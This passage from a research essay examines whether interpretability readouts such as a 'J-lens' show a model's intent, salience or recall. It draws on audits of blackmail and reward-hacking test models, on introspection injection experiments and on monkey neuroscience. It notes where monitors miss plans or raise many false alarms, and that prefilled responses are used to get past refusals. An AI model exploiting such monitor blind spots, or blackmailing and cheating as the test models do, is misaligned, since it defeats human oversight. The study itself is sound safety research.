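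On the first benchmark, at least, the word representations that training added helped produce the behaviour. A comparable test on the reward-hacking organism would remove the representations of "secretly", "trick" and the other added words, then count how often the model still cheats. Without that test, the readout is better evidence of what the training was about than of what the model is trying to do.

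### A source of hypotheses

Nanda, who replicated the core findings on an open model, expects the J-lens to be moderately useful for auditing and would like to try it on Google's Gemini. He sees it mainly as a source of hypotheses an auditor might not have thought of. He doesn't expect it to flag everything important, and he expects many false positives, both from errors in the method and from people misreading its output. He adds that hardly any interpretability technique does better by this standard.

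Nanda also distinguishes techniques that find a model's variables from those that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens in the first group. This limits what the J-lens can show about intent, because whether *blackmail* is a topic, an option or an aim depends on how later computation uses it.

Interventions can supply some of the missing information, but Nanda expects errors in the lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for readouts. An ablation removes only part of the concept. Pushing the activation further in the opposite direction would remove more of it, but would also alter anything else the vector contains by mistake. So when an ablation doesn't change the behaviour, the concept may still have contributed to it.

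The audits don't show how often a word like "leverage" appears in harmless conversations, so it's impossible to say how much suspicion it should raise. A separate test by Gurnee and colleagues gives some idea of the scale of the problem. They scored activations from Opus 4.6 by how strongly the lens listed "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words. Another method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing an unspoken suspicion of being tested, and the score distinguished these from the unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

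This is respectable for two words, but flagged positions are very rare. Suppose that a threshold catches 60% of them and 10% of the others, which is roughly what such an AUROC allows. It would then pick out

$$0.6 \times 198 \approx 119 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 93{,}802 \approx 9{,}380$$

positions respectively, so only about one alarm in 80 would be correct. That could still be useful if a person or another model checked the alarms, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a model of anything.

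Gurnee and colleagues accept that their method can also miss things, and they don't claim that every plan has to pass through the J-space. A misaligned behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass it, just as the model continued a Spanish passage without relying on the *Spanish* vector. The lens might also miss a plan that involves a concept with no single-token name. At some positions, the researchers can't make sense of the top words and can't tell whether they are noise or something they fail to recognise. They recommend using the lens alongside other methods to flag transcripts, and don't consider it sufficient for monitoring.

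### Descriptions in sentences

A list that contains "leverage", "executive" and "affair" doesn't show who is threatening whom, so several methods turn an activation into sentences. One inserts the activation into a prompt and has the model explain it. Another trains a second model to answer questions about activations. A third, the natural-language autoencoder, trains one model to write a description $D(h)$ of an activation $h$ and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction $R(D(h))$ close to $h$.

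Because the two models learn together, an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The first model might write "the AI suspects a test" for every activation from an email scenario, and the second could learn to reconstruct those activations from that phrase. The phrase would then help with reconstruction even if it were false of the audited model.

The describing model has also learned how stories tend to go, so it could add blackmail to its description when the activation contains only traces of an affair, an executive and a shutdown. One way to check is to give it the emails without the activation. If it still writes that the assistant is considering blackmail, its description of the activation reveals little about the audited model beyond what can be inferred from the emails.

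Two methods can disagree about what a model represented, and it can be hard to tell which is right. A user wrote to Opus 4.6 in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian. According to a natural-language autoencoder, the model had represented the user as Russian from the start, before the word "vodka" could have affected its activations. The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those positions. The model may have picked up an earlier cue that the lens missed, or the autoencoder's describing model may have guessed that the user was Russian.

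That claim was one of 18 in a test of automated auditing by Gurnee and colleagues. An AI investigator used one of the methods to judge claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. It did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on the other two. But the answer key was based on findings made with the autoencoder, so the investigator lost marks on the Russian claim for correctly reporting what the J-lens showed.

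The team also built an "oracle lens", which makes it harder for the two models to develop a private code. One model proposes short phrases, and a second turns each phrase into a vector. A weighted sum of these vectors has to approximate the activation. The second model is trained first and then frozen, so it can't adapt to false descriptions. But the reconstruction is less complete, capturing 31% of the variance on average.

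On the blackmail emails, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him" at the end of a message. At the timestamp of the email that announced the shutdown, it produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the model continued the text from that timestamp, it wrote only "2 hours ago", so the phrase about deletion isn't simply a prediction of the next few words.

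The phrase "my own deletion" seems to show whose perspective it is, which a list of single words can't do, but "my" may partly reflect the two models' training data. The oracle learned from activations on the assistant's side of conversations, and the second model's training phrases came from the assistant's replies, where first-person phrases are common. "Blackmail him by revealing" describes a plan better than "leverage" does, but someone who merely expected the assistant to turn to blackmail could have the same phrase in mind.

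### Did the model mean to say it?

The simplest way to learn what a language model intended is to ask it. Its answer might draw on a record of its earlier state, or it might be the most plausible explanation inferred from the conversation. Lindsey designed an experiment to distinguish these two possibilities.

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the answer with a random word, such as "bread" for a sentence unrelated to bread. In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically replied that it was an accident. They could do so without access to their earlier state, since anyone reading the transcript can see that "bread" is a strange answer.

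Lindsey then repeated the trial, but added a vector for *bread* to the model's activations before "bread" appeared in the answer. The transcript was the same, but the model now often said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had occurred to it.

The full experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with another Claude model judging whether each reply disowned the word. Let $a$ be the share of replies that did. Lindsey measured the effect as

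$$\min(a_{\text{none}},\, a_{\text{random}}) - a_{\text{matching}}$$

where the subscripts stand for no injection, an injection of some other concept and an injection of the matching one. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, and smaller but above zero in many of the others. Lindsey reports each model's best result over all layers and injection strengths, which makes small effects look larger than they are.

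As a control, Lindsey injected *bread* during the follow-up question. This didn't have a similar effect, so the vector doesn't just make the model more favourable to the word when it answers. Lindsey also checked that models could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure the injection hadn't overwritten what they read.

The most effective layer in Opus 4.1 was slightly past the middle of the network. Lindsey suggests that attention heads compare the word in the answer with what the model had been about to say. Such a check would be useful in practice, because people often write part of a model's response themselves to get around its refusals.

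So at least some models, when asked what they intended, use information from before the answer. It's less clear that this information is an intention. Lindsey took the vector for *bread* from the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread". Bread was both the topic of the question and what the model was about to discuss, so the vector may carry salience as well as a plan to say the word. The model might later check only whether *bread* was active earlier. To test this, researchers could give the model a sentence that mentions bread, ask it to name an animal and fill in "bread" as its answer. The model should disown the word if it checks its intentions, but might accept it if it checks only for earlier activity.

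The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" may also be closer to the truth than it seems, because the injection could have made it choose "bread" if Lindsey had let it answer freely. Repeating the injection and letting the model choose its answer would show how often it says the word.

If it would seldom have done so, the experiment shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. The invented reasons are wrong in any case, since Lindsey caused the model to represent the word. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who commented on the J-lens work, mention a similar effect in people called choice blindness, in which experimenters give people something they didn't choose, and they often fail to notice and explain why they chose it.

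### Other explanations for accurate self-reports

Lindsey also told models that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Claude models in ordinary use almost never claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none.

A vector could raise the number of correct detections by making the model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and the model didn't answer "yes" more often. The injection could also give the model a plan to talk about the concept, and the model might claim to have detected a thought only because that is the easiest way to bring the concept up. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected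 nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

The model's ability to notice an injected concept depends heavily on being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept, so counting yes answers would have greatly overstated its self-knowledge.

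Some evidence suggests that these reports depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads that carry J-space content from one token to later ones. Disabling them reduced the rate at which a model reported an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads from the same layers didn't reduce it. Therefore, if a plan never enters the J-space, the J-lens won't show it and the model may be unable to report it either.

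Related studies of self-knowledge have also run into confounds, several of which Lindsey reviews. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that behaviour, and argued that this showed privileged access to their own workings. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. They found no further advantage to self-prediction after accounting for similarity.

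Ji-An and colleagues showed that models can learn from labelled examples to report how far their activations lie along a given direction. But sentences with similar activations usually have similar meanings, so a model could learn to give the right label from the meaning alone. Studies of whether models recognise their own writing have produced conflicting results, and in one the models picked the answer they judged best, regardless of its source.

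Plunkett and colleagues avoided some of these problems by training models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for several attributes. The models could then report roughly how much weight they gave each attribute without seeing any of their own choices. They could not have inferred these weights from common sense or from the conversation. However, these reports describe lasting tendencies, and a model that describes its tendencies accurately may still misreport its goal in a particular conversation.

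## Experimental designs that separate the three

When the possible causes of an activation always occur together, no readout or self-report can show which of them produced it. Neuroscientists have faced this problem too. In 1975, Vernon Mountcastle and colleagues recorded from cells in the posterior parietal cortex of monkeys and concluded that the area contains a command system for movement. In 1978, Robinson, Goldberg and Stanton attributed the same activity to visual attention. As Batista (1999) points out, the two groups agreed about the data. The cells fired when a monkey reached for or looked at something it wanted, and the monkey would also have been attending to that object.

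A delay between seeing and moving makes the activity even harder to interpret. In a delayed saccade task (a saccade is a quick eye movement), a light flashes briefly to one side. The monkey keeps looking straight ahead for about a second, then looks at where the light was. Many cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the posterior parietal cortex, keep firing during the delay, while the monkey is in the dark. This activity could represent where the monkey is attending, where it remembers seeing the light, or where it is about to look. These possibilities roughly correspond to salience, recall and intent, and in this task the location is the same for all three.

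### The eye-or-arm task

In *Coding of intention in the posterior parietal cortex*, Snyder, Batista and Andersen (1997) kept the place the same and varied the movement. A monkey looked at the central one of nine buttons and held it down. After 750 milliseconds, a light flashed on another button for 150 milliseconds. Red meant the monkey would have to look at that button, and green meant it would have to reach for it without looking. After a delay of 1 to 1.6 seconds, the central lights went out and the monkey made the movement in complete darkness. A cell that marks only an attended or remembered place should fire equally after either colour.

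In 373 of 652 cells, activity during the delay depended on the direction of the coming movement. Most of these cells showed this effect before only one type of movement, 21% before eye movements and 47% before arm movements. The cells may have been less specialised than these percentages suggest. A cell counted as specific to arm movements if the effect of direction was statistically significant before arm movements but not before eye movements. With 8 or 16 trials per condition, a cell with similar effects before both could easily reach significance for only one.

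The locations of the cells are better evidence. In LIP, 28 of 47 active cells were specific to eye movements and 5 to arm movements. In a neighbouring area, which the researchers called the parietal reach region, 68 of 95 were specific to arm movements and 9 to eye movements. Cells preferring red light and cells preferring green light would be unlikely to cluster in different areas.

Colby and Goldberg objected in 1999 that reaching might require less attention than a saccade, which would explain why LIP was less active before reaches. Snyder, Batista and Andersen (2000) replied in *Intention-related activity in the posterior parietal cortex* that the reach region should then also have been less active before reaches, but it was more active.

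Some cells fired before both movements. This may have been because they marked the place, or because the monkey planned a reach to the button even when it only had to look at it. To prevent such unused plans, the researchers flashed red and green on opposite sides, so that the monkey had to look one way and reach the other. Of the apparently unspecific cells they tested, 62% now followed only one of the movements, which brought the share of specific cells to 84%. Similarly, a detector in a language model may fire on a control prompt if the model forms a plan that the prompt didn't call for.

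In a follow-up, a second flash at the same place either confirmed the planned movement or switched it between a saccade and a reach. In the reach region, a green flash produced a much stronger response when it changed the plan from a saccade to a reach than when it confirmed a reach. A red flash produced a small response whether or not it changed the plan, so novelty doesn't explain the difference. LIP showed the same pattern for saccades. The samples were small (17 cells in the reach region and 20 in LIP).

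Mistakes can also show whether neural activity reflects an instruction or a plan. One monkey had not yet learned the colour code and sometimes looked at green buttons and reached for red ones. Batista recorded from one reach cell that day, and its activity matched the movement the monkey made rather than the colour of the light. The published example has only two errors of each kind, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence for the result.

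### Looking away from the cue

In all these versions, the monkey moved towards a place where a light had flashed. A cell that marked the light's location, but fired more when the light signalled an eye movement, could therefore look specific to saccades. The anti-saccade task separates the light's location from the direction of the movement by having the monkey look the opposite way.

Funahashi, Chafee and Goldman-Rakic used this task in *Prefrontal neuronal activity in rhesus monkeys performing a delayed anti-saccade task* (1993), which Shores (2014) quotes. They recorded from 108 cells in the prefrontal cortex. A cue appeared on the left or right for half a second, and after a three-second delay the monkey had to look towards its location or the opposite way. They tested 51 cells to see whether delay activity followed the location of the cue or the direction of the movement, and in 30 it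 followed the location of the cue.

One of these cells fired during the delay after a cue on the right, even when the monkey was about to look left. It also did so when the monkey mistakenly looked at the cue instead of away from it. Other cells fired before rightward eye movements, whichever side the cue had been on. An ordinary delayed saccade task could not have distinguished the two kinds of cell.

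Gottlieb and Goldberg used anti-saccades to study LIP in 1999 and found that most cells there also followed the cue. This is compatible with the eye-or-arm results, because the eye-or-arm task tests whether activity depends on the type of movement, while the anti-saccade task tests whether it depends on the movement's direction.

In one task, however, two lights flashed in turn and the monkey then looked at their locations in the same order. During the delay, 77% of LIP cells represented the target of the next eye movement, even though the other light had flashed more recently. *Simultaneous Representation of Saccade Targets and Visual Onsets in Monkey Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Gottlieb, Kusunoki and Goldberg, 2004) describes cells that respond both when an object suddenly appears and before a saccade to its location, so LIP probably represents both.

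A cell can also change what it represents during a trial. When experimenters told monkeys only partway through the delay whether to look towards the cue or away from it, some prefrontal cells switched from representing the cue's location to representing the direction of the coming movement. Researchers who claim that a cell holds a memory or a plan should therefore specify when in the trial it does so.

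### Value and salience

LIP cells also fire more for an eye movement that will earn a larger reward. The increase could reflect value or salience, because a picture that promises a larger reward also attracts more attention. An experiment that offers only rewards therefore can't separate the two.

Leathers and Olson (2012) added penalties. A threat of a large penalty has less value than a threat of a small one, but it is more salient. If $f$ is a cell's firing rate, the informative quantity is

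$$f(\text{large penalty}) - f(\text{small penalty})$$

which should be negative for value and positive for salience. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Olson was a professor, the monkeys chose small penalties over large ones, but LIP cells fired most for pictures associated with a large reward or a large penalty. Leathers (2015), in *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain*, reports that cells in the amygdala fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties, as value predicts. The task could evidently reveal a value signal where there was one.

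Newsome and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't reproduced the delay activity that others had found in LIP. According to the 2014 review *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, they questioned whether Leathers and Olson had recorded from the same kind of cells and whether the task could reveal signals for the value of an action. Leathers and Olson answered that nobody disputed their main finding that activity early in the decision was stronger for larger penalties.

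Leathers later used pictures that looked almost identical, so that the better option couldn't immediately attract attention. The monkeys still chose well, but the effect of reward in LIP was now late and weak, and no more cells showed it than chance would predict. Together, these experiments are good evidence that early LIP activity reflects salience, but weaker evidence about what later activity reflects. *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice* also cites growing evidence that LIP's subdivisions have different functions, so researchers who record from different parts may get different results.

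A concept such as *blackmail* could be strongly active in a language model because the option matters to the decision, rather than because the model favours it. A test should therefore include important options that the model clearly avoids.

Knowing what a cell's activity follows doesn't tell us what the activity does. *Effect of reversible inactivation of macaque lateral intraparietal area on visual and memory saccades* (Li, Mazzoni and Andersen, 1999) reports consistent changes in two monkeys' saccades when LIP was temporarily inactivated. In another experiment, LIP activity reflected monkeys' decisions about which way a set of dots was moving, but inactivating the area didn't impair their performance. LIP may therefore matter for one task and not for another, even if its activity follows the response in both.

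### Making the explanations disagree

All these tasks make explanations that usually predict the same activity predict different activity. For the anti-saccade task, let $c$ be $+1$ for a cue on the right and $-1$ for a cue on the left, and let $m$ be the same for the direction of the movement. Suppose that a cell's firing rate is

$$r = b + \beta_c c + \beta_m m$$

where $b$ is its baseline and the two $\beta$s measure how strongly it follows the cue and the movement. In the ordinary task $m = c$, so the rate is $b + (\beta_c + \beta_m)c$. More data will give a better estimate of the sum, but will never show how much each part contributes. In the anti-saccade task $m = -c$, and the rate becomes $b + (\beta_c - \beta_m)c$. With both the sum and the difference, a researcher can solve for $\beta_c$ and $\beta_m$. (This assumes that the cell follows the cue equally in both tasks, which may not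 be true.)

### Crossing mention, description and requirement

The same approach works for *accountant*. Each prompt is a short form with one entry for Maria's neighbour and one for Maria, followed by "Maria works as". A researcher measures how strongly *accountant* is active at "as" and how likely the model is to write "an" next.

The prompts vary whether the form names the profession (N), whether it describes the profession so that the model can retrieve the word (D), and whether a correct continuation requires the word (R).

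| Prompt | Neighbour's entry | Maria's entry | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baker | lawyer | a lawyer |
| N | accountant | lawyer | a lawyer |
| D | keeps company books, files tax returns | lawyer | a lawyer |
| ND | accountant, keeps company books, files tax returns | lawyer | a lawyer |
| NR | lawyer | accountant | an accountant |
| DR | lawyer | keeps company books, files tax returns | an accountant |
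| NDR | lawyer | accountant, keeps company books, files tax returns | an accountant |

Of the eight combinations of these three two-valued factors, researchers can't build the one with R alone. If the form neither names nor describes an accountant, nothing makes "accountant" the correct word, and an instruction to write it would have to name or describe it. A model might choose the word spontaneously, but then the researcher hasn't assigned the requirement and can't compare prompts that differ only in R.

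N and NR contain the same words, as do D and DR, and ND and NDR. Only the person the entry belongs to changes, so a detector that counts words can't distinguish the prompts in each pair. Half the forms should list Maria first, because otherwise *accountant* would always be more recent when the task requires it. The entries contain no articles, so the model can't copy "an" from the form.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern at "as":

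| Why *accountant* is active | Where it should be stronger | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | In prompts that name it, whoever it belongs to | None on "an" |
| Recall without further use | In prompts that describe it, whoever the description is about | None on "an" |
| A plan to write it | In prompts that require it, whether the form names or describes it | "An" becomes less likely, but only where "accountant" should follow |

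An activation can reflect all three factors, so a researcher should estimate how much each contributes. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Activations are in arbitrary units, and the probabilities are for "an" before and after the researcher removes the *accountant* direction.

| Prompt | Activation | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
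| N | 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ND | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| NR | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| DR | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| NDR | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

To find the effect of naming the profession, compare prompts that differ only in that respect and don't require the word:

$$\tfrac12\left[(1.1 - 0.1) + (1.5 - 0.7)\right] = 0.9$$

For the description, the same calculation gives

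$$\tfrac12\left[(0.7 - 0.1) + (1.5 - 1.1)\right] = 0.5$$

The effect of the requirement is the average over the three pairs with identical words:

$$\tfrac13\left[(2.3 - 1.1) + (1.8 - 0.7) + (2.7 - 1.5)\right] \approx 1.17$$

Taking the average of the three prompts with the requirement and subtracting the average of all four without it would give 1.42. That is too high, because the four include a prompt with no trace of *accountant* and the three include no counterpart to it.

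In this example, all three factors activate the concept. A monitor with a threshold of 1.0 would fire on N and ND, where the model has no reason to write "accountant", as well as on the three prompts where it does. Removing the direction separates them much better. The drop in "an" is larger by 0.47, 0.49 and 0.47 in the three pairs.

That difference is partly due to the scale, since a probability of 0.07 can't fall by 0.48. Log-odds don't have this limit, and removing the direction lowers the log-odds of "an" by about 0.17 for N and 2.52 for NR, so the difference remains large. A better check is to make Maria an architect instead of a lawyer in the first four prompts. "An" is then already likely, and removing the *accountant* direction should have little effect on it. If "an" still becomes much less likely, the direction probably carries information about the article or about professions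 in general.

The researcher should also force the model to write "an" and check whether removing the direction at "as" makes "accountant" less likely to follow, since a plan should affect the noun as well as the article.

### Naming one profession and writing another

In the three prompts that require "accountant", the model also has to recall Maria's profession, so the effect of the requirement may include recall at "as" that is unrelated to writing the word. A version of the anti-saccade task can separate the profession on the form from the one the model has to write.

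The form gives Maria's usual job as either accountant or lawyer. The text then says that accountants and lawyers are either keeping their own jobs today or swapping them, and ends with "Today Maria works as". Both words appear in every prompt. The researcher measures the activation of *accountant* minus that of *lawyer*. These values are again invented:

| Usual job | Rule | Correct continuation | *Accountant* minus *lawyer* |
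|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Keep | an accountant | 1.8 |
| Accountant | Swap | a lawyer | −0.6 |
| Lawyer | Keep | a lawyer | −1.8 |
| Lawyer | Swap | an accountant | 0.6 |

Let $c$ be $+1$ if Maria is usually an accountant and $-1$ if she is usually a lawyer, and let $w$ be the same for the word the model should write. If the measured difference is $\beta_c c + \beta_w w$, the first two rows give

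$$\beta_c = \frac{1.8 + (-0.6)}{2} = 0.6, \qquad \beta_w = \frac{1.8 - (-0.6)}{2} = 1.2$$

The measurement tracks the word the model is about to produce twice as strongly as it tracks the usual job. Under the swap rule, a monitor that reads the job on the form would predict the wrong word every time.

If the rule comes after the usual job, activations before the rule can't reflect which word it will require, although they may reflect a default in which Maria keeps her job. A researcher can then read the activations token by token and see whether they switch, as some of the monkeys' prefrontal cells did.

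Trials in which the model fails to swap also help to separate the plan from the correct answer. If the model writes "an accountant" when it should have written "a lawyer", a measure of the plan should have favoured *accountant*, while a measure of the correct answer would still favour *lawyer*. The model may be unusually uncertain on such trials, so researchers should compare them with correct trials in which it was equally uncertain.

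Even a measurement that follows only $w$ might reflect the job the model has inferred rather than a plan to write it. To test this, the researcher could end some prompts with "Is Maria working in an accounting job today? Answer yes or no." The model still has to infer her job, but it doesn't have to write "accountant". If the concept is just as active before "yes" as it was before "an accountant", the simplest explanation is that the activity represents the inferred job. A plan to write the word should add to this activity, or at least affect the choice of article in a way that the inferred job alone does not.

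### Wordings, random directions and direct effects

Researchers should fit the detector on some wordings and test it on others, because a thousand prompts that all end in "Maria works as" are nearly the same example repeated. The test set should include new sentences, such as "Her job title makes her", and professions that weren't in the training set. Researchers should calculate the margin of error from the number of independent wordings, not the number of prompts.

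Comparisons with random directions can also be too easy. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of its squared length, or about 0.02%. Suppose that the *accountant* direction accounts for 1%. Removing it then changes the activation by a distance

$$\sqrt{0.01 \times 4096} = 6.4$$

times as large as removing a typical random direction would. To make the comparison fair, the researcher should scale the random changes to the same size. They should also remove other directions that are equally active at "as", such as the one for a different profession, because a random change may affect the model less than any meaningful change of the same size.

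The researcher also needs to rule out a direct effect of the direction on the score for "an". The architect prompts may reveal such an effect, but freezing the features in later layers, as Hanna and Ameisen did, is a stricter check.

### What a null result would mean

Removing *accountant* might have no effect on "an". If the model always writes "a", even when "accountant" should follow, there was no planning to disrupt. If it normally chooses the right article, the next step is to check that the intervention works. Removing the direction immediately after "an", when the model is about to write the noun, should make "accountant" less likely. The amygdala recordings gave Leathers and Olson a similar check by showing that their task could detect value.

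If the intervention passes this check, the researcher can replace the model's whole activation at "as", in the same layer, with the one from a prompt that calls for "a lawyer". If the article changes, the relevant information was in that layer but outside the direction. If it doesn't change, later layers may be getting the information from other tokens. The researcher would need to rule out such routes before concluding that the model isn't using the upcoming noun to choose the article.

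A small average drop rules out a large effect only if the margin of error is also small. Suppose the average drop is 0.02 and the drops for different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.16. With 40 wordings, the 95% margin is about 0.05, which rules out anything close to the 0.48 in the example above. With four wordings, the margin is about 0.25, so a fairly large effect remains possible.

### Matching the design to the claim

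Some of the claims in this table need only a comparison of prompts, while others need an intervention or a different kind of task.

| Claim | Minimum design | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is active because the text mentions it | The same text with and without the mention, leaving the topic in place | The concept is equally active without the mention |
| The model retrieved the concept | A description that never names it, and a similar one that points to a different concept | The activation doesn't change when the description does |
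| The activation follows the coming output and not the cue | A rule that makes the same cue call for different outputs | The activation stays the same when the rule changes the output |
| The model uses a planned word to choose earlier words | Removal or replacement before those words, with equally large control changes and a check of direct effects | The earlier words don't change, although the intervention works elsewhere |
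| The model is pursuing an outcome | A task in which researchers can move the goal, block a route to it or guarantee it | The model takes the same steps whatever happens to the goal |
| The goal belongs to the system and not to a character | The same plan attributed to a character, to the user and to nobody, with real actions available | Replacing the plan changes the story but not the system's actions |
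| The model is saying something it believes to be false | A neutral test of what it believes, before any pressure to say otherwise | Its belief changed along with its answer |
| The model intends to deceive | The test of belief, plus a change in whether the false statement would mislead anyone | It makes the same statement when nobody could be misled |
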